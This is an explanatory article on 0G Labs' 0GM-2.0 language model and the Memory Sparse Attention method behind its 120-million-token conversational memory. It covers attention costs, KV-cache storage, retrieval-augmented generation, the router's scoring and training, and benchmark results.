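# 0GM-2.0, the 0G Labs model with a 120-million-token memory

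## What 0G Labs announced, and the terms needed to follow it

0GM-2.0 is a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, with an added memory for past conversations. Zero Gravity Labs, an AI and blockchain company that trades as 0G Labs, released it on 3 December 2026. The model has 35 billion parameters and, according to the company, can draw on up to 120 million tokens of stored text. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Riley (2026), in *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory*, got the "120 times" by comparing the 120 million tokens with the 1 million that today's leading models accept as input.

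Customers can use the model through 0G Private Computer, 0G's online service. According to *Models*, the service's catalogue, the 120 million tokens are a limit per account, and the model recalls earlier conversations across sessions by quoting the original messages instead of a summary. It accepts and produces only text, with up to about 65,000 tokens of output per request. The memory design is called Conversational Memory Sparse Attention (CMSA). It builds on a method that the company EverMind published in March 2026 and had tested on models of up to 4 billion parameters. 0G also claimed in the title of its announcement that AI agents that do research and improve themselves had trained the model, and that it was the first memory model created this way, as well as the largest.

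Riley's article ran as an exclusive on SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, and rests largely on what 0G Labs told him. He quotes only Michael Heinrich, the company's co-founder and chief executive. The benchmark results, which put 0GM-2.0 ahead of much larger rivals on most of ten tests, come from the company's internal testing, and Riley reports no independent tests. The article is therefore good evidence of what the company claims and that the product is on sale, but much weaker evidence that the memory works as described when it is anywhere near full.

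0G Labs was founded in 2023 and worked on blockchains, which are ledgers shared across many computers, before it turned to language models. Riley reports that it raised $35 million in March 2024 and another $40 million in seed funding that November. BriefGlance's *0G Labs Quietly Trained Largest Decentralized AI Model in 2025* also reports a $250 million "token commitment" from investors; these tokens are tradable digital assets, not tokens of text. The company sells private computing and encrypted storage, and runs its own blockchain, which is compatible with the software of Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. It launched the blockchain's main network and tradable token in September 2025 (0G Labs, 2025). Two months earlier, it had published a paper with China Mobile on training models of more than 100 billion parameters across scattered computer clusters with slow connections, which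 it presented as a breakthrough (0G Labs, 2025). It released its first in-house model, 0GM-1.0, in May 2026.

### Tokens, parameters and the context window

Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates one token in its Gemini models with about four characters, and 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words. Short words are often a single token, and long ones are split into several. At that rate, 120 million tokens are about 72 to 96 million words, or 720 to 960 novels of 100,000 words each. In 2024 Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, equated 100 million tokens with about 750 novels or 10 million lines of code, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. By that measure, 120 million tokens are about 900 novels or 12 million lines.

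For a memory of conversations, time may be the better measure. Somebody who exchanged 20,000 tokens a day with the model, roughly 14,000 words, would need more than 16 years to fill the account. A coding agent, meaning a model that works through a programming task by itself and reads files and error messages as it goes, might get through a million tokens a day, and would fill it in four months. (Both daily rates are assumptions for the sake of scale.)

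A parameter is one of the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. 0GM-2.0 has 35 billion parameters, which would take up 70 gigabytes at two bytes each. These numbers store what a model learned in training, and they don't change in ordinary use. A model can therefore use information from last week's conversation only if it receives that information again from outside.

Information usually reaches a model through its context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take as direct input at one time. A chat application typically sends the whole conversation so far with each new message, which is why the model seems to remember what the user wrote earlier. Once the conversation outgrows the window, the application has to cut or summarise part of it. Heinrich told Riley that every model today "has a point where it starts to forget", and a conventional chat application reaches that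 point when the conversation no longer fits in the window.

### Context windows in December 2026

The table gives the context windows of leading models and a few others relevant to the comparison. Where possible, the figures come from the developers' documentation, namely Anthropic's *Models overview* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The rest come from 0G's catalogue and two reference sites, AI Toolbox and LLM Reference's *Best Long Context LLMs (2026)*.

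| Model | Context window (tokens) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,048,576 | AI Toolbox |
| Qwen4-Max, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,000,000 | 0G |
| Grok 4.7 | 500,000 | AI Toolbox |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 | LLM Reference |
| 0GM-2.0 | 262,144 | 0G |

The models most people would call leading therefore have context windows of about 1 million tokens. That total can include output as well as input. GPT-6 Astra's 1,050,000 tokens, for example, allow at most 922,000 of input and 128,000 of output. Some Chinese models have a little more on 0G's service, which lists 1,179,648 tokens for GLM-5.3 and 1,441,792 for one release of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although 0G's descriptions of both give the figure as 1 million. Some Grok models have less. xAI's *grok-4.6* lists 500,000 tokens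 for that model, and its successor has the same window, while the older Grok 4.3 has 1 million.

The last row shows that 0GM-2.0 has a smaller window than any of its rivals in the table. Its 120-million-token memory is a store outside the window, so the size of that memory is not directly comparable to the size of a window.

Windows well above a million tokens do exist. Google offered 2 million with the earlier Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to its *Long context*. Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in April 2025, has 10 million and is available from several cloud providers, but aicentral's *The million token models* reports independent tests in which its recall got worse beyond 1 million. Magic announced LTM-2-mini, a 100-million-token model, in August 2024, and LLM Reference's *Concepts & capability filters* lists no provider that offers it. The start-up Subquadratic launched in May 2026, promising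 12 million tokens, according to SiliconANGLE's *Subquadratic launches with $29M to bring 12M-token context windows to AI* (2026). Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ* calls the product "SubQ 1M-Preview" and presents the 12 million tokens as a research result.

A model with a large window also may not use all of it well. In its entry for GLM-5.4, a Chinese model with a 1-million-token window, 0G advises that the best results come within 512,000 tokens.

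### Why long inputs are expensive

Most leading developers have stopped at about the same context length, largely because of the computation that attention requires. Attention is the operation by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one.

For every token, the model computes three vectors (lists of numbers) called the query, the key and the value. Loosely, the query represents the kind of information that would be useful at this point in the text, the key represents the kind of information the token carries, and the value represents the information itself. The model multiplies the current token's query with each earlier token's key to get a score for that earlier token. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the model multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. For example, if three earlier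 tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, a paper on running long-context models efficiently, give the standard formula for a whole text at once:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all L tokens, one row per token, and d is the length of each vector. The computationally heavy part is QKᵀ, a table with L rows and L columns, because full attention compares every token with every other. (A model that writes from left to right needs only half of the table, since each token is compared only with itself and earlier ones, but that half still grows with the square of L.) Making a text ten times longer, from 1,000 tokens to 10,000, multiplies the number of entries by a hundred, from a million to a hundred million. Going from 1 million tokens to 120 million would multiply it by 120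 × 120, or 14,400. The model repeats the operation in each of its layers, the successive stages of computation, with several "heads" working in parallel in each layer.

A model can avoid repeating part of this work. The key and value of a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same however long the text becomes. Models therefore keep the key and value vectors of all tokens already read in a store called the KV cache. The first pass over the input fills the cache. After that, the model compares each new token's query with the stored keys. The cache does not remove the quadratic growth, as Liu and colleagues point out, because the number of comparisons over the whole text is the same. It also creates a storage problem.

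How much storage depends on the shape of the model. Take one with 36 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, vectors of 128 numbers in each head and 2 bytes per number, a plausible shape for a model of a few billion parameters. Every token leaves behind one key and one value in each head of each layer:

2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes, or about 147 KB per token

A token of English is about four bytes of plain text, so the cache is about 37,000 times the size of the text it represents. The next table scales the cache up and compares it with the 141 GB of memory in an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip.

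| Tokens in the cache | Size of the cache | H200 chips needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 262,144 | 39 GB | 1 |
| 1 million | 147 GB | 2 |
| 100 million | 14.7 TB | 105 |
| 120 million | 17.7 TB | 126 |

That is for one user, and it leaves no room for the model's parameters. Larger models need more memory. Magic calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, would need 638 H100 chips per user just to store the cache for 100 million tokens. At 80 GB per H100, that is about 51 TB, or three and a half times the cache of the small model above. Under full attention, the machine would also have to read the whole cache for every token it wrote.

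Sparse attention deals with the computing half of the problem. The model quickly estimates which earlier tokens matter most and runs attention only over the top k, so computation in the main step grows with L × k instead of L × L. But any token could matter to a later question, so the model has to keep them all, and the cache still grows in proportion to the text. In the designs that Liu and colleagues study, it grows faster than before because the quick estimate needs its own stored keys. Their example is DeepSeek-V3.2, a large Chinese model with sparse attention, running on eight H200 chips. Each worker (one of the parallel copies of the attention part of the model) has room for about 655,000 tokens, enough for six users with 100,000 tokens each. Liu and colleagues therefore move most of the cache to the host computer's ordinary memory and fetch back the vectors that the model selects.

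Customers pay some of these costs. xAI charges different rates for Grok 4.6 requests over 200,000 tokens, and 0G's catalogue lists a higher rate for Claude Haiku 5.5 prompts over 100,000. So developers have a reason to send fewer tokens even when a model accepts a million.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

The common way to send fewer tokens is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a separate search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Google's *Long context* attributes RAG's rapid adoption to the small context windows of earlier models. Typically, a program cuts the documents into passages, and a small "embedding" model turns each passage into a vector that represents its meaning. The embedding model also turns each question into a vector, and the search system picks the passages whose vectors are closest to it. The application then pastes those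 passages into the context window, and the language model answers as if the user had supplied them with the question.

RAG needs very little storage. One of the embedding models on 0G's service produces vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a vector takes up about 8 KB at 2 bytes per number. At 500 tokens per passage, 120 million tokens make 240,000 passages, and their vectors need about 2 GB. The text itself adds half a gigabyte. The full KV cache for the same material was 17.7 TB.

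Because the model reads only the passages the search returns, its answer depends on the search finding the right ones. A single vector describes a whole passage only coarsely, and the passage that matters may not resemble the question. Suppose a user asks which city Anna's brother works in. One old message says that Anna's brother is called Tom, and another, months later, says that Tom has started a job in Leeds. The second message contains neither Anna's name nor the word "brother", so a single search on the wording of the question may well miss it. This is a multi-hop question, one that can be answered only by joining facts from two or more passages. A RAG system can get around the problem by searching again after reading the first result, though this takes extra steps, so the weakness is more one of simple RAG than of RAG in general.

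0G Labs bases its case for 0GM-2.0 on questions of this kind. The company told Riley that external search can struggle when an answer depends on details scattered across a long history. Its alternative is to let the model look things up in a built-in memory. The company has in mind a coding agent that must trace how a change in one file affects the rest of a large program.

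## How Memory Sparse Attention stores and finds information

0G Labs adapted 0GM-2.0's built-in memory from Memory Sparse Attention (MSA), a method that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) at EverMind, the Shanda Group and Peking University described in *MSA*. They took Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from Alibaba, changed its attention layers, and trained it to answer questions from a store of up to 100 million tokens. They justify aiming for that scale with a 1986 estimate that a person's long-term memory holds about a billion bits, or roughly 200 to 300 million tokens at 3 to 5 bits per token.

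Before any question arrives, an MSA model reads every document once and saves a compressed version of the resulting keys and values in a memory bank. When a question comes in, a trained part of the model called the router scores everything in the bank and picks 16 documents. The model then writes its answer while attending to the question and to the compressed keys and values of those documents. For harder questions, it searches several times and reads the original text of some documents between searches.

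A "document" is whatever piece of text the operator stores as a unit. In a memory of conversations, a document could be a single message or a whole day's exchange.

### Turning documents into memory

The model reads each document on its own. A token can attend to earlier tokens in the same document, but never to another document. In every layer, each token has a hidden state, the vector that represents it at that stage of the computation. An ordinary attention layer multiplies the hidden state by trained matrices to get the token's query, key and value. MSA adds a matrix that produces a fourth vector, the routing key. For document i, in one attention head:

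Kᵢ = Hᵢ W_K

Vᵢ = Hᵢ W_V

Rᵢ = Hᵢ W_R

Hᵢ holds the hidden states of the document, one row per token. W_K and W_V are the matrices that Qwen's model already had for keys and values, and W_R is the new matrix for routing keys. Kᵢ, Vᵢ and Rᵢ hold the resulting keys, values and routing keys, also one row per token. Each head has its own W_K, W_V and W_R. The model uses the routing keys only for searching, so training can change how it searches without directly changing the keys it uses for attention.

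Next comes the compression. MSA cuts the document into chunks of 64 tokens and averages the vectors in each chunk. For the keys of the first chunk:

K̄₁ = (k₁ + k₂ + … + k₆₄) / 64

Here k₁ to k₆₄ are the keys of the first 64 tokens, and K̄₁ is the single key that replaces them. Values and routing keys are averaged the same way. A 1,000-token document therefore takes up 16 entries in the bank, the last of which covers only 40 tokens. Each entry has one averaged key, value and routing key per head and layer.

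Averaging takes little compute but can hide a detail. Suppose a question matches the direction (1, 0), and one token in a chunk has that routing key while the other 63 have (0, 1). The average is (0.016, 0.984), which barely matches the question. The method therefore needs the relevant information to show up in many of the chunk's tokens. This happens to some extent, because by the later layers each token's hidden state also reflects the text before it, and training favors routing keys that still work after averaging.

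Memory Sparse Attention can miss connections between documents because it reads each one separately. If the second message in the earlier example about Anna's brother Tom had said only "He has started a job in Leeds", and the operator had stored it as its own document, nothing in its vectors could connect "he" with Tom. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method struggles when the evidence in different documents is tightly linked. People rarely repeat names in every message, so how much this matters for conversations depends on how the operator divides them into documents.

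### How the router scores a document

The question goes through the same model, and each of its tokens gets a routing query from another new matrix. The router compares these queries with the routing keys in the bank by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

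A chunk has a routing key in each head, and the question has a routing query for each token in each head, so one chunk gets many similarities. The router reduces them to one score:

S(i, j) = maxₜ meanₕ cos(q(t, h), r(i, j, h))

S(i, j) is the score of chunk j of document i. The vector q(t, h) is the routing query of question token t in head h, and r(i, j, h) is the chunk's averaged routing key in the same head. The router averages the similarities between these vectors over the heads, then takes the maximum over the question's tokens. For example, a model with two heads might receive a question with two tokens, "Anna" and "brother". If "Anna" has similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 with a chunk, its mean is 0.5. If "brother" has 0.7 and 0.5, its mean is 0.6, so the chunk's score is 0.6, the larger of the two means.

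A document then takes the score of its best chunk:

s(i) = maxⱼ S(i, j)

The router ranks all documents by s(i) and keeps the top k, where k is 16 in EverMind's model.

A toy example with one head, one question token and two-dimensional vectors shows the whole procedure. The routing query is (1, 0), and k is 2.

| Document | Routing keys of its chunks | Chunk scores | Document score |
|---|---|---|---|
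| A | (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) | 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |

The router picks A and B. If it had averaged each document's chunk scores, A would have scored 0.4 and ranked second to B. Taking the maximum means that when a long document has one relevant passage, the rest of its text doesn't lower its score. The rule slightly favours long documents, since more chunks give more chances of a high score.

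The released code may not follow the formula exactly. According to anonymous notes in Chinese on the version of 6 May 2026, also titled *MSA*, the published model skips the division by the vectors' lengths when it answers questions, although the training code includes it. If so, chunks with longer routing keys have an advantage that cosine similarity would have removed. The result of the toy case would stay the same because all its vectors have length 1.

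### What the model reads

MSA puts the compressed keys and values of the chosen documents in front of the question's own:

K_ctx = [K̄ of the chosen documents; K_q]

V_ctx = [V̄ of the chosen documents; V_q]

Output = Attention(Q_q, K_ctx, V_ctx)

K_q and V_q are the full-resolution keys and values of the question and the answer so far, and Q_q holds the queries of the same tokens. The semicolon joins two lists end to end. K_ctx and V_ctx are the combined lists, and Attention is the ordinary operation, with its softmax and weighted sum. The model includes all chunks of a chosen document, even those that scored badly. If the 16 documents have 1,000 tokens each, they add about 256 entries to the context, instead of the 16,000 that their full text would add.

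The router makes its selection when the question arrives and keeps it while the model writes the answer. Many other sparse-attention methods make a new selection for every new token.

### Why only the later layers search

EverMind's model has 36 layers and uses the router only in the last 18, according to its model card, *MSA-4B*. Each of those 18 layers selects documents separately, so different layers can attend to different documents. In the first 18 layers, the question attends only to itself. The documents still pass through these layers one by one because the later layers need their hidden states.

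Chen and colleagues report that searching in the early layers worked badly, which they attribute to hidden states there not yet representing meaning at a high enough level. An early layer may represent little more about "bank" than the word and its neighbours, so a search there would return passages about rivers as well as lenders. Restricting the search to the later layers also halves the size of the memory bank, since the model doesn't need to store the documents' keys and values from the early layers.

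### Why every document starts at position zero

The attention formula by itself takes no account of word order. Qwen's model, like most current ones, adds order through rotary positional embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. For a pair of two-dimensional vectors, the score of a query at position n against a key at position m is then

|q| |k| cos(α + (n − m)θ)

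where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the query and the key, α is the angle between them before rotation and θ is the rotation per position. The score depends on the positions only through the distance n − m. (Real models rotate many such pairs at different speeds.)

A model learns to handle the distances between tokens that occur in its training, and tends to fail at much longer ones. EverMind trained its model on texts of up to 64,000 tokens. If the model numbered 100 million tokens consecutively, a question at the end would be up to 100 million positions away from the evidence, more than a thousand times the longest distance in its training.

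MSA avoids the problem by numbering each document from zero. The highest position in the bank then depends on the length of the longest document, not the number of documents. TechTalks' *How Memory Sparse Attention scales LLM memory to 100 million tokens* says the 10,000th document looks just like the first to the model's attention. The question's numbering starts at position k, which is 16 here, and continues through the answer. The documentation for EverMind's *MSA* code says this offset is meant to preserve the order of background, question and answer.

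This is how a model trained on 64,000 tokens can run on 100 million. It never has to handle 100 million positions, and it attends to only 16 documents at a time. Search is still difficult because the model must find the right document among far more candidates than in training, and position numbering can't help with that. A single document much longer than 64,000 tokens would also take the model beyond the positions it saw in training.

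If every document's positions start at zero, they don't show which of two documents is older. The model has to get that from the text, for example from a date at the top of each message. This matters more for conversations than for the question-answering that EverMind tested.

### Training the router

Qwen's model had no router, so EverMind started the new matrices from random numbers and trained the whole model further on 158.95 billion tokens. The data contained 17.9 million queries with documents, or about 8,900 tokens per query. Its sources included scientific papers and the works they cite, question-and-answer sites, news articles, product reviews and computer code. EverMind limited all but one of the about 38 sources to half a million queries each to keep the mixture balanced. The mixture includes training questions from MS MARCO, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, three collections that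 EverMind also used for testing.

The model's main task in this stage was to write the identification numbers of the documents relevant to a query. Chen and colleagues call this generative retrieval. The usual loss for language models, which measures how much probability the model gave to the correct next token, also works for these numbers. A second loss trains the router directly:

L_aux = −(1/|P|) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢ⁺/τ) / (exp(sᵢ⁺/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ⁻/τ)) ]

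P is the set of documents relevant to the query, and |P| is the number of documents in it. The score of the i-th relevant document is sᵢ⁺, and sᵢⱼ⁻ is the score of the j-th irrelevant document compared with it. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in score affect the loss. This type of loss is called contrastive because it depends on how far the relevant documents score above the irrelevant ones.

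The toy documents scored 0.8, 0.6 and −1, and the anonymous code notes give the released model's temperature as 0.1. If A is the relevant document, the fraction in the formula is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If B is relevant instead, the fraction is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, so training pushes B's score up and A's down. With a temperature of 1, the two losses would be 0.69 and 0.89, and the router would get a much weaker training signal when it wrongly ranked A above B.

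EverMind combined the two losses in different proportions over time. During a warm-up, the total was

L = 0.1 L_LLM + L_aux

with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.0001. L_LLM is the usual language-model loss. In the main phase the weights changed places,

L = L_LLM + 0.1 L_aux

and the learning rate fell to 0.000006. The order makes sense, because a model can't learn much from retrieved documents while the router still picks them at random.

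Chen and colleagues describe the method as trainable "end to end" and count this as its main advantage over RAG, where the search system and the language model learn separately. The formulas support a weaker version of the claim. The router's scores decide which documents enter the context but don't appear in the attention formula afterwards, so a wrong answer can change how the model reads the documents it received. Only L_aux directly trains the router to fetch different ones. The router and the language model still learn at the same time and from the same hidden states, unlike in simple RAG, but the router needs training data in which the relevant documents are already marked.

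EverMind then fine-tuned the model on question-answering in two stages. The first used contexts of 8,000 tokens. For the second, EverMind removed faulty examples from the data and extended the context to 64,000 tokens. In the paper, EverMind doesn't say whether it kept L_aux in the loss during fine-tuning. If it dropped L_aux, the router's matrices stayed fixed while the hidden states they worked on kept changing.

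Outsiders can't easily repeat the training. The code notes list programs for running and testing the model, but no training scripts. *MSA × Qwen3.5*, a re-implementation, follows the same two-phase schedule and provides its own scripts. It reports a reproduction on a single GPU with about 0.16 billion tokens, a thousandth of what EverMind used. Its records also show that an attempt at the 64,000-token stage failed because it ran out of memory.

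### Searching more than once

A single search often isn't enough to answer a multi-hop question. MSA handles such questions with Memory Interleave, a loop in which the model names documents, receives their original text and searches again. Suppose document 12 is the message about Anna's brother, document 45 is the one about Tom's job, and the user asks, "Which city does Anna's brother work in?"

1. The router compares the question with the whole bank. Document 12 scores well because it mentions both Anna and a brother. Document 45 mentions neither and may not make the top 16.
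2. The model attends to the compressed vectors of the chosen documents and writes the number 12, followed by a marker that closes the list.
3. The program that runs the model looks up document 12 and adds its original text to the question.
4. The router searches again with the longer question, which now contains the name Tom. A chunk takes the score of its best-matching question token, so "Tom" alone can lift document 45 into the top 16.
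5. The model writes the number 45, and the program adds the text of that document.
6. The model writes a marker that ends the retrieval, and then it answers, "Leeds".

The model determines how many documents to name in each round and when to stop. To train this behaviour, EverMind split each chain of searches into separate examples with one retrieval step each.

MSA selects documents in two steps. In each layer, the router makes a quick, approximate choice of 16 documents by comparing vectors. The model then picks from the documents it has seen by writing their numbers, which brings back the exact wording that the averaged vectors can't fully preserve. In EverMind's tests, removing the original text lowered the scores more than any other change. An MSA model therefore depends heavily on pasting text into the input, a step that any RAG system also has. That text takes up ordinary context at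 full length, so ten documents of 1,000 tokens each add 10,000 tokens.

Errors build up along the chain. If the model names the wrong document in the first round, the second search starts from the wrong name. If each step independently had a 90% chance of success, a chain of three would succeed 73% of the time.

The Anna example also makes the method look better than it should, because once the model knows the name Tom, a plain keyword search for "Tom" would find document 45 too. In a thread titled *MSA* on the forum Hacker News (chaosprint, 2026), a commenter made this objection to the paper's own two-step example, where a person's full name appears in both the question and the document. The commenter asked how MSA compares with a language model that can simply run text searches. The question is fair because such a model can also search repeatedly and needs no special memory. MSA should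 have the clearer advantage where the second document expresses the connection in different words, which an example with matching names can't show.

### How much storage 100 million tokens need

The bank must hold three averaged vectors for each chunk, in each of 18 layers and 8 heads. Each vector has 128 numbers, at 2 bytes per number. (The model has 32 heads for queries but only 8 for keys and values, so several query heads share one key head.) For one of the three kinds of vector:

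100,000,000 / 64 = 1,562,500 chunks

1,562,500 × 18 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 57.6 GB

The three together take 172.8 GB. Chen and colleagues report about 56 GB for the routing keys and 169 GB for the total, about 2% less, and don't explain the difference.

An ordinary KV cache for the same model and text would take 14.7 TB, about 85 times as much. Averaging over 64 tokens and storing only half the layers reduces the size of the keys and values by a factor of 128. The routing keys add 50% to that reduced size, so the overall reduction is a factor of about 85.

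At about 1,700 bytes per token, the bank is still over 400 times the size of the text itself and around 100 times the size of the RAG vectors for the same text.

EverMind ran its model on two Nvidia A800 GPUs with 80 GB each. The full bank alone exceeds their combined 160 GB, so EverMind uses a method called Memory Parallel, which keeps the routing keys on the GPUs and the rest of the bank in the host computer's ordinary memory.

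| Part of the bank | Size for 100 million tokens | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Routing keys | 57.6 GB | the two GPUs, half on each |
| Keys | 57.6 GB | ordinary memory |
| Values | 57.6 GB | ordinary memory |

The split follows from how often the system needs each part. Every search goes through every routing key, but it needs the keys and values of only the 16 chosen documents. With documents of 1,000 tokens, those come to about 19 MB across all 18 layers, which the system can copy to a GPU in a moment. If the routing keys were in ordinary memory as well, the system would have to move all 57.6 GB for every search. Over a connection that carries 25 GB a second, that takes more than two seconds. A GPU that reads its own memory at 2 TB a second, roughly the A800's speed, gets through its half in about 15 milliseconds. (These times are estimates from hardware speeds and leave out the computation.)

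Each GPU also holds a full copy of the model, about 8 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. When a question arrives, the system sends the question's routing queries to both GPUs. Each GPU scores its own half of the bank, and the system merges the results to find the best 16 documents overall. One A800 could in principle hold the model and all the routing keys, but it would have only about 14 GB left for computation.

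The similarity scores can take up a lot of room. A 50-token question produces a table of 50 × 1,562,500 scores in each head, or 1.25 GB per layer with 8 heads and 2 bytes per score. After Memory Interleave has added five 1,000-token documents, the table would grow to about 126 GB. The system therefore computes it in smaller blocks, so it never has to hold the whole table at once.

### How the cost grows

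Chen and colleagues use O-notation to describe how much computation each stage needs. It shows how that amount grows and ignores constant factors. L is the number of tokens in the memory, G the average length of a document, M the length of the question, P the chunk size of 64, k the number of chosen documents and T the length of the answer.

| Stage | Cost | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding the documents | O(LG) | once |
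| Searching the bank | O(ML/P) | for every search |
| Writing the answer | O(T(M + kG/P)²) | for every answer |

Encoding takes L × G operations because the memory has L/G documents and attention within each one takes G² operations. For 100 million tokens in documents of 1,000, that is 100 billion operations, 100,000 times fewer than the 10 million billion (L²) needed for full attention over the whole text. This reduction depends on keeping the documents short. If an operator stored an entire history as a single document, G would equal L and encoding would again take L² operations.

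Encoding still takes a lot of computation. A 4-billion-parameter model performs about 8 billion operations per token, so 100 million tokens need about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations. Two A800s that each sustain 125 trillion operations a second would take almost an hour. Another commenter in chaosprint's thread concluded that nobody should expect to send such a model 100 million tokens and get an immediate reply. This is less of a problem for a memory of conversations, because the text arrives gradually and the system can encode each part as it comes.

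Once the bank exists, the computation needed to answer a question grows in proportion to the size of the memory. The next table is for a 50-token question and 1,000-token documents.

| Tokens in memory | Chunks | Comparisons per head and layer | Size of routing keys | Entries the model attends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 15,625 | 0.8 million | 0.6 GB | about 300 |
| 10 million | 156,250 | 7.8 million | 5.8 GB | about 300 |
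| 100 million | 1,562,500 | 78 million | 57.6 GB | about 300 |

With a hundred times more memory, the search takes a hundred times more computation, but writing the answer takes the same amount. The search is also fast for its size because it consists of simple comparisons that GPUs do very quickly.

Memory Interleave multiplies the computation, because each round adds another search with a longer question. The paper doesn't give times for a single search or a whole chain of them. A reader asked EverMind for these times on the code-sharing site GitHub, in *Clarification on Multi-hop Inference Pipeline, Re-routing Overhead, SFT Details, and Naming Convention*, and also asked whether the system processes the whole extended question again in each round or only the new text. Processing only the new text would take much less computation, because if the system kept the scores from earlier rounds,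 it would need to compare only the added tokens with the bank. The formulas show that a question to a 100-million-token memory takes a manageable amount of computation, but without measured times they don't show that it is faster than several rounds of RAG.

### Attention or retrieval?

The same GitHub reader questioned the name, because sparse attention usually picks individual tokens within one text, while MSA picks whole documents from an external bank. The reader proposed "Sparse Retrieval with Attention-based Fusion", and the commenter on encoding also considered MSA closer to RAG built into the model. *MSA Survey* (2026) names Memorizing Transformers (2022) and LongMem (2023) as MSA's closest predecessors, since both stored a model's internal vectors and retrieved the relevant ones later.

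"Retrieval" is the more informative word for what a memory of 100 million tokens can do. If each document is 1,000 tokens long, the memory holds 100,000 documents, and each layer attends to 16 of them. Even if all 18 layers selected entirely different documents, one search would retrieve 288, or about 0.3% of the memory. That is plenty when the answer is in one or two places. But a question such as "How many times have I complained about my landlord?" requires every relevant message, and the model cannot detect how many the router left out. Full attention doesn't guarantee a correct count either, but it lets the model attend to all the relevant messages.

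MSA still differs from ordinary RAG because its search uses the language model's own hidden states, in 18 layers that EverMind trained for the purpose. The model also receives the chosen documents as precomputed keys and values, so it can weigh 16 of them before it requests the full text of any.

### Adding and changing memories

Because the model encodes each document separately, an operator can replace one without changing the rest, which TechTalks notes as a side benefit of the numbering from zero. By the same logic, adding a document requires only one pass over the new text, and deleting one means removing its entries. All three changes are simpler than fine-tuning a model on new facts.

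But Chen and colleagues describe the encoding as a one-time job on a fixed collection, and *MSA Survey* criticises the published material for saying almost nothing about how to write or update memories. A memory for conversations needs rules for when to store a message, where one document ends and the next begins, and what to do when facts change. Suppose a message about Tom moving to York arrives a year after the one about Leeds. Both messages stay in the bank and match a question about where he works. Unless the text includes dates, the model can't tell which is out of date.

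## What the tests of the original 4-billion-parameter model showed

EverMind tested its model mainly by filling the memory bank with documents and asking questions that those documents answer. A second language model, the LLM judge, scored each answer from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference answer. Its instructions were to give 5 to an answer that matched the reference in substance, 4 to one with all the core information and a little redundant material, 3 to a slightly incomplete one, 2 to one with large gaps, 1 to a wrong one and 0 to an unrelated one.

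### Nine question-answering datasets

Chen and colleagues compared MSA with two groups of RAG systems on nine public datasets. In the first group, the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the answers. In the second, a much larger model, either Qwen3-235B or Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the answers, and a stronger search model found the passages. Some systems in both groups also had a reranker, a model that reads the question together with each of 100 candidate passages and moves the best to the top. Every RAG system ran three times, with 1, 5 and 10 passages, while MSA determined how many documents to fetch.

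The table shows the best result that any RAG setting in each group reached on each dataset.

| Dataset | Type of question | Memory bank (tokens) | Best RAG, same model | Best RAG, larger model | MSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | web searches | 7.34 million | 3.032 | 3.028 | 4.141 |
| Natural Questions | web searches | 1.47 million | 3.494 | 3.756 | 3.545 |
| DuReader | web searches, in Chinese | 277,000 | 3.848 | 4.051 | 4.155 |
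| TriviaQA | trivia | 10 million | 4.430 | 4.740 | 4.621 |
| NarrativeQA | books and film scripts | 538,000 | 3.638 | 3.427 | 3.395 |
| PopQA | facts about people and things | 1.18 million | 3.315 | 3.396 | 3.433 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | multi-hop | 722,000 | 3.330 | 3.583 | 4.280 |
| HotpotQA | multi-hop | 1.35 million | 4.022 | 4.225 | 4.061 |
| MuSiQue | multi-hop | 1.41 million | 2.095 | 2.647 | 2.211 |
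| Average of the column | | | 3.467 | 3.650 | 3.760 |

The two RAG averages slightly overstate RAG's performance because they use the best setting for each dataset, which nobody could know in advance. The best single setting averaged 3.372 with the same Qwen model and 3.580 with a larger model. MSA's average of 3.760 is 11.5% and 5.0% higher, respectively. If every answer had scored either 5 or 1, these averages would correspond to 69% correct answers for MSA, 59% for RAG with the same model and 65% for RAG with the larger one.

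MSA's overall lead over the larger models comes from two datasets, MS MARCO and 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it beat their best setting by 1.15 and 0.70 points. On the other seven, MSA averaged 3.632 and that setting averaged 3.663. MSA's lead over RAG with the same Qwen model holds on those seven as well, at 3.632 to 3.453. The table is therefore decent evidence that MSA improves on ordinary RAG for a model of this size, but weaker evidence that a small model with MSA beats a large one with RAG.

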